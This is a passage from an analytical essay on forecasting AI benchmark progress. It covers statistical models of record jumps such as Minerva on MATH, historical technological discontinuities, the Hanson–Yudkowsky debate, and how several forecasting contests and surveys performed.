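| Close to steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Late bursts are evidently common, but the 22% figure doesn't measure how often large jumps happen. A burst at the end of a nearly flat curve may be only a few points high. The figure also leaves out benchmarks whose record jumps at the start and then barely moves, because those count as early risers.

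Ott and colleagues measure a single step by its share of the total gain so far. Minerva's step accounts for about half of the gain on MATH, but that share shrinks as the record rises. It was 100% on the day Google announced Minerva, and 69% once the record had reached 69.6%. A large share also means little on a benchmark with few steps. MATH has had three under the forecasting rules, so the average share is a third, and Minerva's is only one and a half times that.

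Ott and colleagues got their data from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. From a sample of 365 papers, they estimated that the site included only about a third of the papers with record scores. Missing results make steps look larger. If a record rises nine times, by 2 points each time, and the site lists every third result, the data will show three steps of 6 points.

### A model of step sizes

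Erdil and Sevilla took their benchmark data from the same website, but they began with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible. Speedrunning has a much longer record of improvements, with 1,731 world records in the 25 categories they studied, while no benchmark in their data had more than 13 improvements. The speedrunning records fell by smaller and smaller amounts, regularly enough to forecast.

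They then applied the idea to 1,552 improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, all scored between 0% and 100%. In their equation, the size of the t-th improvement, measured in log-odds, follows

ln(size) = α + β ln(t) + ε.

Here α sets the typical size of a benchmark's first improvement, β sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is random variation that follows a bell curve. Each benchmark has its own α, but these values are also assumed to follow a bell curve. Results from all the other benchmarks therefore help estimate α for a benchmark with only a few results.

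To fit the model, Erdil and Sevilla took the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements and left out the last improvement on each. They found:

- an average α of −1.545, so the median first improvement is e^(−1.545) = 0.21 in log-odds, such as a rise from 50% to 55%
- a β of −0.573, so the typical improvement shrinks by a third each time the number of improvements doubles
- a variance of 0.203 in α between benchmarks
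- a variance of 1.16 in ε

The last figure matters most for jumps. It means that improvements at the same stage of a benchmark's life vary widely in size. The top of the range that contains 95% of them is about 54 times the bottom.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the model on the 254 improvements they had left out. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts no change.

| Forecast | Average error | Error with large misses weighted more |
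|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Model, improvements shrinking as above | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Model, improvements shrinking exponentially | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The model cut the average error by 37%, but it was compared with a weak baseline. Every case in the test was an improvement, so the baseline was bound to be wrong each time. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla used a stronger baseline, a moving average of recent improvements, but benchmark histories were too short to build a good one. The model also forecasts only the size of the next improvement, not its timing.

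The figure of once in fifty comes from the standard deviation of ε, which Erdil and Sevilla round to 1. An improvement two standard deviations above the median is then e² ≈ 7.4 times the median, and about 2% of improvements should be at least that large. About 2% of the model's actual errors were off by a factor of 7.4, which Erdil and Sevilla loosely call an order of magnitude. With the unrounded standard deviation of 1.08, the probability of an improvement at least ten times the median is 1.6%, or one in 61.

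At a rate of one in fifty, someone who follows 30 benchmarks that each get one new record a year should see a step this large about every 20 months. A single benchmark has about an 8% chance of at least one such step in its first four improvements. Both figures are based on treating improvements as independent, but one new method can raise several records at once, so large steps probably come in bunches.

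### Minerva in the model

Minerva's gain of 2.61 in log-odds was the first improvement on the MATH record, and about 12 times the median for a first improvement. Nothing else was known about how MATH scores move, so the spread has to include the variation between benchmarks as well as ε. The number of standard deviations above the median is

(ln 2.61 + 1.545) / √(1.16 + 0.203) = 2.50 / 1.17 = 2.14.

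The chance of a first improvement at least that large is 1.6%. Among 435 benchmarks, about seven should start with one.

If the comparison starts from davinci-002's 19.1%, which nobody had published before Minerva, the gain is 1.46. The same calculation gives

(ln 1.46 + 1.545) / 1.17 = 1.64,

and a probability of 5%. This still treats Minerva as the first improvement. If davinci-002 had really held the record, Minerva would have been the second, and second improvements are usually smaller. On the other hand, a large first improvement would have suggested that MATH moves in large steps. Allowing for both lowers the probability to 3.7%.

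These percentages are rough and probably too low. Erdil and Sevilla included only benchmarks with at least four record scores, which would often exclude a benchmark that one or two jumps had nearly solved. MATH is also a biased choice, since people discuss it because of its jump, and finding one 1.6% event among hundreds of benchmarks is unremarkable.

The data also end before Minerva and long before reasoning models. Erdil and Sevilla noticed that progress on a few speedrunning records had suddenly sped up after a slow period. They had too few examples to model such breaks, so the benchmark model does not allow for them.

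### Why repeated attempts don't explain the records

Erdil and Sevilla reject a model in which each new AI system's score is a random draw from one fixed distribution, because its predicted timing is badly wrong. Under that model, the record is the best draw so far, and a large jump is a lucky draw.

If the current record is at the edge of the top 10% of possible draws, beating it will take ten draws on average. The new record can lie anywhere in that top 10%. On average it will be at the edge of the top 5%, so the next record will take about 20 draws. In the long run, the number of draws needed grows by a factor of about 2.7 (e) with each new record. The factor is larger than 2 because a few records are so extreme that beating them takes a very large number of draws.

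If researchers make attempts at a constant rate and the first wait is three months, the fifth wait should be nearly 14 years. The actual waits stay about the same or lengthen slowly. On MATH, 11 months passed between Minerva's record and the 69.6% score, and then 16 months until o1. The second wait was about 1.5 times as long as the first, though two waits are very little evidence.

The model can still fit the data if the number of attempts is assumed to grow exponentially. The economist Charles Jones gets this growth by treating each attempt as a combination of known ideas, since N ideas can form 2^N combinations. Erdil and Sevilla answer that anyone who can freely choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts can reproduce any record curve, so the fit explains very little. Some growth in attempts is realistic, because more people and money have gone into AI over time. But a forecaster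 would need to measure that growth separately for the model to be useful.

### Newer evidence

Extending these datasets has become harder. Coursera reports that Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, although its old data remain public. Akhtar and colleagues' study covers 60 benchmarks through November 2025, but it measured how close together the top five scores were, not how much scores had risen at each step.

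Successive records on the Epoch Capabilities Index are an alternative source of data, though a small one. Epoch AI lists 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024, 142.7 for o1 in December, 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and 147.1 for o3 in April. The steps are 6.0, 2.0 and 2.4 points. The trend over this period was 14 points a year, so the largest step equalled about five months of progress and came three months after the previous record. None of these steps resembles Minerva's jump on MATH, but three are too few to show how often a very large one happens.

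A broad index should be smoother than a single benchmark. If one of ten equally weighted benchmarks jumps by 43 points and the others don't change, the average rises by 4.3 points. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies similar reasoning to research. When thousands of people work on a problem, they split it into parts, so a sudden advance on one part either adds little to overall progress or slower progress on the others limits its effect. The argument is weaker if a single method improves many parts at once.

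The same document reviews sudden rises on individual tasks as models grow, and finds that most are 50 points or less. It gives only a few cases of a rise from chance level to over 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to make language models fail. Both rises came with at least a roughly tenfold increase in training computation, so they might have looked gradual if models in between had been tested. These comparisons are between model sizes, but a record can also jump because a method changes, as it did with Minerva.

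The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise concludes that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible. It relies on statistical models of past benchmark scores and calls the evidence "highly limited".

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' project on ships, explosives and other technologies covers a longer period, with 38 trends in about 21 areas. (*Discontinuous progress in history*, an update by Grace (2020), gives the number of trends as 37 in its opening and 38 in its summary.) The table gives the size of jumps in years of earlier progress, the project's measure, and "large" means at least 100 years.

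| | All above 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust discontinuities, because one event can affect several trends. About a third of the trends had at least one such discontinuity. In a typical trend, 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities, and the chance of one in any given year was about 0.1%.

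The similarity between the 1.4% and Minerva's 1.6% is mostly coincidence, because the first figure counts steps worth a century of earlier progress and the second counts steps of a certain size in log-odds. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and AlexNet's contest, had no discontinuity worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

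Some of the jumps happened for the same reason as sudden rises in all-or-nothing benchmark scores: earlier progress didn't count until it passed a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly the distance. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

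The size of a jump can also depend heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier sizes better.

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. This may be the most useful pattern for forecasters because, if it holds generally, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace. Grace describes it as a quick observation that still needs checking.

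### Hanson, Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued with his former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky since about 2008 over whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thinks this would require unusually lumpy progress, in which a single team finds an advance so large that nobody else can keep up. He expects AI to resemble other fields, where most of the value comes from many small innovations.

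Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson imagines that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. The chance of it arriving next year is then 0.5% if it will come from one discovery that could happen at any time, but practically zero if it needs thousands of small advances.

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It surpassed human players after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence against Hanson. Discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go had improved the program. It was simpler than its predecessors, and one company had built it without needing components from a wide market of suppliers. In about two years,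 Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and powerful tool, and that doing most of the world's work would take complicated combinations of many tools. He also argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one unusually large event is little evidence about a distribution. For example, a single big earthquake or terrorist attack shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how common big ones are. In the 2019 interview, he accepted that AlphaGo was a large jump, but thought it was consistent with how uneven progress in computing had been over the previous 70 years.

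Hanson wrote that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple design with a lot of computation beat more specialised systems.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning research is unusually lumpy. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if it is, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. He predicted that citations would be about as unequal as in most fields.

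The test relies on *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), which found that citations follow nearly the same curve in every field it examined, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. The curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of these ratios form a bell curve, and their variance is 1.3. With that variance, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations. If the variance were twice as large, they would receive about 24%, so the test could detect a field where citations were much more concentrated in a few papers than in other fields.

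But Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) checked the finding on a larger scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, and found that while many fields are fairly similar, quite a few are not. *Science of science* (2022) describes a later adjustment that makes nearly all fields match by also raising the rescaled citations to a power. That doesn't help Hanson if the power differs between fields. Raising a lognormal quantity to a power changes its spread, so the adjustment could remove the difference in lumpiness that he wants to measure.

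Citations also may not track the size of an advance. Researchers tend to cite papers that others have already cited, which by itself makes citations unequal. Hanson acknowledges that citations might depend only on a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same pattern however lumpy its progress was. He considers this unlikely, but unless someone rules it out, finding that a field's citations are distributed in the usual way would only weakly support his view.

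*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures some advances directly, through experiments on innovations that let developers train language models with less computation. Most of those tested had small effects. Together they reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten, roughly 10% of the total improvement by 2023. This is some evidence against the view that small steps add up to most of the progress. However, the study finds that other innovations help more as developers use more computation, so even the benefit of a large one may arrive gradually.

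### How much one jump should change a forecast

Hanson's earthquake comparison works because people already know that earthquakes are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. A single very large event can count heavily against someone who assumed a bell curve.

A forecaster might use a thin-tailed model in which first improvements have a median of 0.21 in log-odds and the chance of exceeding a given size halves with every further 0.21. In this model, an improvement at least as large as Minerva's, which was about 12 times the median, has a chance of about 1 in 4,900. In Erdil and Sevilla's heavy-tailed model, the chance is 1.6%, or 78 times as high. If the forecaster was 95% sure of the thin-tailed model and gave the heavy-tailed model the other 5%, Minerva's result should lower their confidence in the thin-tailed model to about 20%.

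That calculation assumes the forecaster had picked MATH in advance. If the forecaster noticed Minerva because it was the most striking of 435 first improvements, the relevant probability is that of seeing at least one improvement that large. This is about 9% in the thin-tailed model and nearly 100% in the heavy-tailed one, so confidence in the thin-tailed model should fall only to about 62%. Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero has the same weakness, because he chose the example after seeing the result.

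Hanson is largely right for a forecaster who already used Erdil and Sevilla's model. Under their equation, most of a surprising step is due to chance, and only about 15% of it (on the logarithmic scale) is due to the benchmark itself. After Minerva, the expected size of the next step on MATH rises by only 45%, from 0.14 to 0.21.

The next two steps were much larger. The rise to 69.6% was 0.82 in log-odds, and under the updated model a rise at least that large would have had a 12% chance. After a further update, the chance of a rise as large as o1's, which was 2.1, would have been 2%. MATH therefore comes close to meeting Hanson's condition of two big lumps in a row, although the size of o1's step depends on whether the forecasting rules count the 84.3% that GPT-4 had reached with Code Interpreter. If they do, the step was only 1.2.

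## What forecasters predicted and how they did

In August 2021, ten months before Minerva, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest to predict AI progress. The group had released MATH earlier that year. The contest ran on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the record score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

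### The Hypermind contest

Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. Another, Something Something v2, tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a short video. The last measures how often a model correctly labels small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection after an attacker has altered them slightly to mislead it. The contest also had two questions about computing power. Each question had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years.

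Forecasters gave a probability for every range of scores instead of predicting a single score. Hypermind paid them using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. The table compares the crowd's central estimates for 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
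| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals, the ranges that forecasters thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. If the four questions were independent and the intervals accurate, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so unexpectedly fast progress in language models could easily cause both misses.

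Progress on the altered photographs was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because resistance to attack is a safety property, while the other three benchmarks measure capabilities. But a shortfall of 3.8 points on one benchmark, within the credible interval, is weak evidence for a general claim about safety. It does show that the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

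The 12.7% forecast for MATH implied a rise of 0.67 in log-odds within a year. That is about three times the median first improvement in Erdil and Sevilla's data, so the forecast was not especially conservative. The crowd also expected progress to speed up, with scores reaching 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

Steinhardt thought in 2021 that these numbers were too high. Ajeya Cotra (2023) recalls in *Language models surprised us* that he doubted his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. But he assumed the forecasters were right and wondered how they had arrived at their figures. Minerva passed 50% three years early, and Barnett's question settled at 94.8% at the start of 2025.

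Eli Lifland, who once led the leaderboard of the forecasting site INFER, was also more cautious than the crowd, predicting slower progress on every question about its speed. He called MATH an extremely challenging dataset. He still finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 round, slightly above average, because nearly everyone else missed the same two questions.

Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting team that includes Lifland and has a strong track record. Samotsvety predicted what the MATH record would be in 2026, and gave roughly a one-in-four chance that it would be at least 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. By January 2026 the best models scored over 96% on Vals AI's 500 problems, which must have been very far into the tail of the forecast.

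### The resolution date

Minerva came out just in time to count toward the forecasting questions. Cotra dates the paper to 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline, while Steinhardt wrote that the result came out on the day the questions resolved. Cotra may be referring to the paper and Steinhardt to Google's announcement of it. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

Either date met the deadline. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* quotes the rules, which accept the highest score reported by 30 June in a published paper or through a company's official channels. A model could write out its working and train on anything except the test problems. Minerva met these conditions and used no external tools.

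If Google had published on 1 July, the 2022 record might have stayed at 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The other candidate for the record was the 81.1% that Drori and colleagues had reported in a manuscript dated 1 June.

| Version of events | Record on 30 June 2022 | Forecast of 12.7% |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Minerva a day or two later | 6.9% | 5.8 points too high |
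| The same, with 8.8% as the previous record | 8.8% | 3.9 points too high |
| Drori and colleagues' result counted | 81.1% | 68.4 points too low |

Leaving out the 81.1% was reasonable because the figure came from a selective sample, included retries that relied on knowing the right answers, and depended on running programs.

The rules that Steinhardt quotes don't mention calculators, so the ban on programs is open to dispute. The restriction comes from a comment on Metaculus in early 2022, months after the Hypermind crowd made its first forecasts. In a discussion under Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one reader pointed out that the text of the Metaculus question didn't rule out results obtained with programs. A commenter who helped collect the human scores on MATH replied that the questions had always assumed no calculator. Another reader thought calculators should be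 allowed, since nobody can stop AI systems from using them. Steinhardt had the final say in unclear cases, and he settled the 2022 question at 50.3%.

So a day's delay could have turned one of the best-known underestimates in AI forecasting into a small overestimate. That is a good reason not to judge forecasters by a single central estimate when a benchmark's scores move in jumps, but it is a much weaker excuse for the rest of the forecast. According to Cotra, the crowd considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely, yet davinci-002 would probably have passed 30% with voting if anyone had tested it that way.

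The crowd's longer-range forecasts also missed. It originally estimated 21% for June 2023, and the result was 69.6%. That miss is 2.2 in log-odds, larger than the one in 2022, and no plausible delay to Minerva would have changed it.

### Whether the contest's design was to blame

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Lifland complained about this at the time and said he would otherwise have made all his forecasts wider. But he had not reached the limit on the 2022 MATH question, and he later gave a 90% chance that the actual score of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the result.

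The shape of the distribution was probably a bigger problem than its width. A bell curve centred on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of 23 points to have its 95th percentile at 50.3%, and it would then put 29% of the probability on scores below zero. To give a large jump substantial probability, a forecaster needed a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail. Lifland said he would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allowed.

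The prizes were small. Steinhardt calculated that $5,000 per benchmark, divided among 60 to 70 participants, came to about $80 each, or $20 per year of forecasts. The 2022 questions paid less than that because the total prize money for all six questions rose from $3,000 in 2022 to $12,000 in 2025. The 2022 MATH question therefore had about $500 in prizes, or roughly $8 per forecaster. Lifland added that competing for a fixed pot discourages people from sharing their reasoning, and he found very little discussion on the question pages.

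Samotsvety's forecasts are the best evidence that neither the software nor the money explains why the contest's forecasts were wrong. Steinhardt paid the team's members a high hourly rate and let them draw any distribution they liked, and they were surprised too. However, they were forecasting a different year, and some of them also took part in the contest, so their forecasts are not an entirely independent check.

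Forecasters had almost no results to work from, and one reader of Steinhardt's review argued that this should have made them less certain. The reader reasoned that when researchers have tried only a couple of models on a new benchmark, nobody knows how much an ordinary effort would achieve, and cited the rise on LAMBADA from 7.3% to 49% as a precedent. The reader thought even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted the benefit of hindsight. Lifland accepted the general criticism. He wrote that he had paid too little attention to how fast scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks, and had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to the field.

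Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the crowd. He based this mainly on his own reaction and some conversations, since hardly any researchers had written down their predictions. For the same reason, it is impossible to say how many people expected the jump.

### A better second year

In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. His median for MATH was 73%, and the Metaculus community's was 74%. The Hypermind crowd's median was 64.1%, up from the 21% it had expected a year earlier. The actual result was 69.6%.

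On MMLU, Steinhardt's median forecast was 82% and Hypermind's was 72.5%. The actual result was 86.4%. Steinhardt had called Hypermind's figure too low, because a model that matched the better of two existing models in each subject would already have scored about 74%. The MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's predicted range for the second year in a row.

*AI forecasting two years in* ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt about equal at the top and the Hypermind forecasters last. Steinhardt both competed and judged, which he called "perhaps a bit sketchy". His most important ruling was to exclude the 78.2% score that OpenAI reached after training on test problems. If he had counted it, his median would have been 5 points too low instead of 3 points too high, but Hypermind's would have been 14 points too low, so the ranking wouldn't have changed.

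Two results are too few to show much about who is good at forecasting. The Hypermind crowd improved on MATH, missing by less than 6 points after missing by nearly 38 the year before. Part of the reason is that the record rose by only 0.8 in log-odds in the second year, less than a third of the Minerva jump, just after forecasters had sharply raised their expectations.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

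In 2022, a larger group forecast the same benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate, or superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of prediction. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and then forecast again. The median dates of the two forecasting stages were in July and October, before and after Steinhardt's forecasts.

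In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% before or while they were forecasting, so they gave only about a 5% chance to a further rise of more than 5 points in two years. Steinhardt attributes this to the superforecasters missing Minerva's result, perhaps for lack of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, but he notes that this may be because they had heard about Minerva.

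Both groups had heard about Minerva's 50.3% result by the second stage. One forecaster compared it with the 12.7% prediction and took it as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The AI experts' final median forecast for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%.

The organisers scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. One was about QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and the last was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

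| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did clearly better on all four, but both groups expected too little progress. Lifland had made a similar error on the Olympiad. After Minerva, he moved his median date for a gold medal from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems had perfect scores by July 2026.

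Experts may have been more accurate on these questions because they were more optimistic about technology, rather than because they understood it better. On climate, the experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but this made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so comparing their results is only suggestive.

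Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Neither rule would have helped predict Minerva's score, because a forecast of no change would have given 6.9% and MATH had no trend to extend.

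### FrontierMath before and after o3

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. On 20 December, during the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Only people who answered after the announcement could have known about this jump when they made their predictions.

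By the end of 2024, o3 had already passed the early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI later reported that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high after it. The final result was 40.7%, so the medians were roughly 11% and 51%.

The survey's overall median of 40% was close to the actual 40.7% mostly by luck. It pooled one group whose forecasts were much too low with another whose forecasts were too high, and it would have been different if more people had answered in early December.

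The later respondents may have overshot because they started from a score that was too high. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, whereas the final figure came from Epoch AI's own tests, in which the highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Going from 24% to 51% is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds, and the same gain from 18.7% leads to about 43%, close to the real outcome. These forecasters may therefore have judged the coming year's progress very well. Epoch AI's reviewer instead blames overreaction and admits to the same mistake, having thought in May 2025 that the record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

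The survey is only a rough natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher divide people into groups. Nobody assigned respondents to dates at random, and the excitement over o3 may have attracted people who were already more optimistic.

The other four benchmarks cover machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench) and everyday tasks on a computer (OSWorld). On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert.

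| Benchmark | Record given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 to 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off, by 20 points. The 35% record score was already out of date when the survey went out. The US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but AI Digest didn't know. The respondents expected a gain of 1.1 in log-odds, which would have given about 71% from a starting point of 45%, so the outdated record accounts for nearly half of the error. Epoch AI found two other causes in the explanations that some respondents left. Some had ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking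 scores for fear of scrutiny.

The respondents' uncertainty was about right. Their 80% credible intervals contained the true value 81% of the time on average over the five benchmarks, with 70% on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Only about a third of respondents gave a usable interval, and they were probably the more careful ones. Still, they did much better than the Hypermind crowd did in 2022.

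The respondents were also a very different group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, and half expected machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later.

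### Forecasts that were too high

Contests built around MATH and MMLU give a one-sided picture of how well forecasters predict AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Hypermind contest, commissioned 111 Metaculus questions about many kinds of progress, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias, because forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores were balanced by overestimates of computing power and of the number of papers researchers would post.

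Several of those other questions have little to do with AI capabilities. Prieto points out that the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations, and that paper counts over six months depend on conference deadlines. Lifland, who also took part, thinks he forgot to account for seasonal variation when he predicted paper counts. So the tournament shows that forecasters can be too optimistic about AI as a field, but its benchmark results are consistent with Hypermind's.

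Prieto also checked whether any of the biggest surprises came from a paper that greatly raised the record just before the deadline. None seemed to. Minerva's timing was apparently unusual, and most large errors would still have been errors with any nearby deadline.

*AI 2027* overestimated progress on a benchmark more clearly. This scenario, written by Lifland and others and published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. It predicted that the SWE-bench Verified record would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, an increase less than a fifth as large as predicted. The record was still below 85% at the end of the year, at 80.9%.

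The AI Digest respondents had made the same mistake, with their median of 88%. Some reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb, others that AI companies were working hard on this test. Epoch AI considers both arguments sound and can't fully explain why scores weren't higher. Probably only 5 to 10% of the test's problems are faulty, and different models have together solved 87% of the test. Some respondents may again have started from too high a score. AI Digest refused to count the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, saying the model had had five attempts at each problem.

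AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the project preferred to average by category. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was either on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on whether it is compared with the project's model or with a graph that the project had published with an error. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

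The project is grading its own predictions, but it published them beforehand, and its miss on SWE-bench is clear. Individual enthusiasts were sometimes much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* records one who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, during 2025. No OpenAI model solved one that year.

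During 2025, the people behind *AI 2027* shifted to later dates for advanced AI as results fell short of their scenario. FutureSearch (2026) reports that two of them moved their dates earlier again in the first quarter of 2026.

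## How to forecast a benchmark that may jump

Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for the MATH record of June 2023 was off by only 3.4 percentage points. He set out his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, so readers can check each step against what happened. His method suits improvements that a forecaster can name in advance. A forecast also needs an allowance for unforeseen jumps, which a simple probability model can supply.

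### The rules and the real starting point

A question's rules determine which improvements can count, so a forecaster should read them before thinking about the technology. Steinhardt's research group estimated a roughly 50% chance that somebody would give a model a calculator, which had added 4 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K. But a comment on Metaculus had ruled out calculators months earlier. The mistake mattered little because the group left calculators out of its final list of gains. Where the rules are unclear, a forecaster can forecast separately for each reading and weight each forecast by how likely that reading is.

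The next thing to check is whether the record is out of date. The direct test is to run the best available model on the benchmark, which would have given 19.1% on MATH in June 2022 instead of 6.9%. For MMLU, Steinhardt found a cheaper check that needed only published scores. The record of 67.5% belonged to DeepMind's Chinchilla, which scored 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects out of 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those 19. A model as good as Minerva on them and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would gain

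(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Steinhardt thought there was about a 65% chance that somebody would combine the two models' strengths within the year. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% in October 2022.

### Adding up the sources of improvement

For MATH, Steinhardt's group listed changes that could raise Minerva's score of 50.3% and guessed how many points each would add, using published results where it could. The largest Minerva model had 8.7 times as many parameters as the middle one and scored 7 points higher. Chinchilla, which was trained on more text for its size than PaLM, did about as well as a PaLM-style model four times as large. Training PaLM on as much text for its size as Chinchilla should therefore add somewhat less than 7 points, and Steinhardt guessed 4.

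The group found the most room for improvement in how a system chooses among its sampled solutions. On at least 68% of the problems, one of the middle model's 256 solutions reached the right answer by correct reasoning, so a perfect way of choosing could score 25 points higher than voting did.

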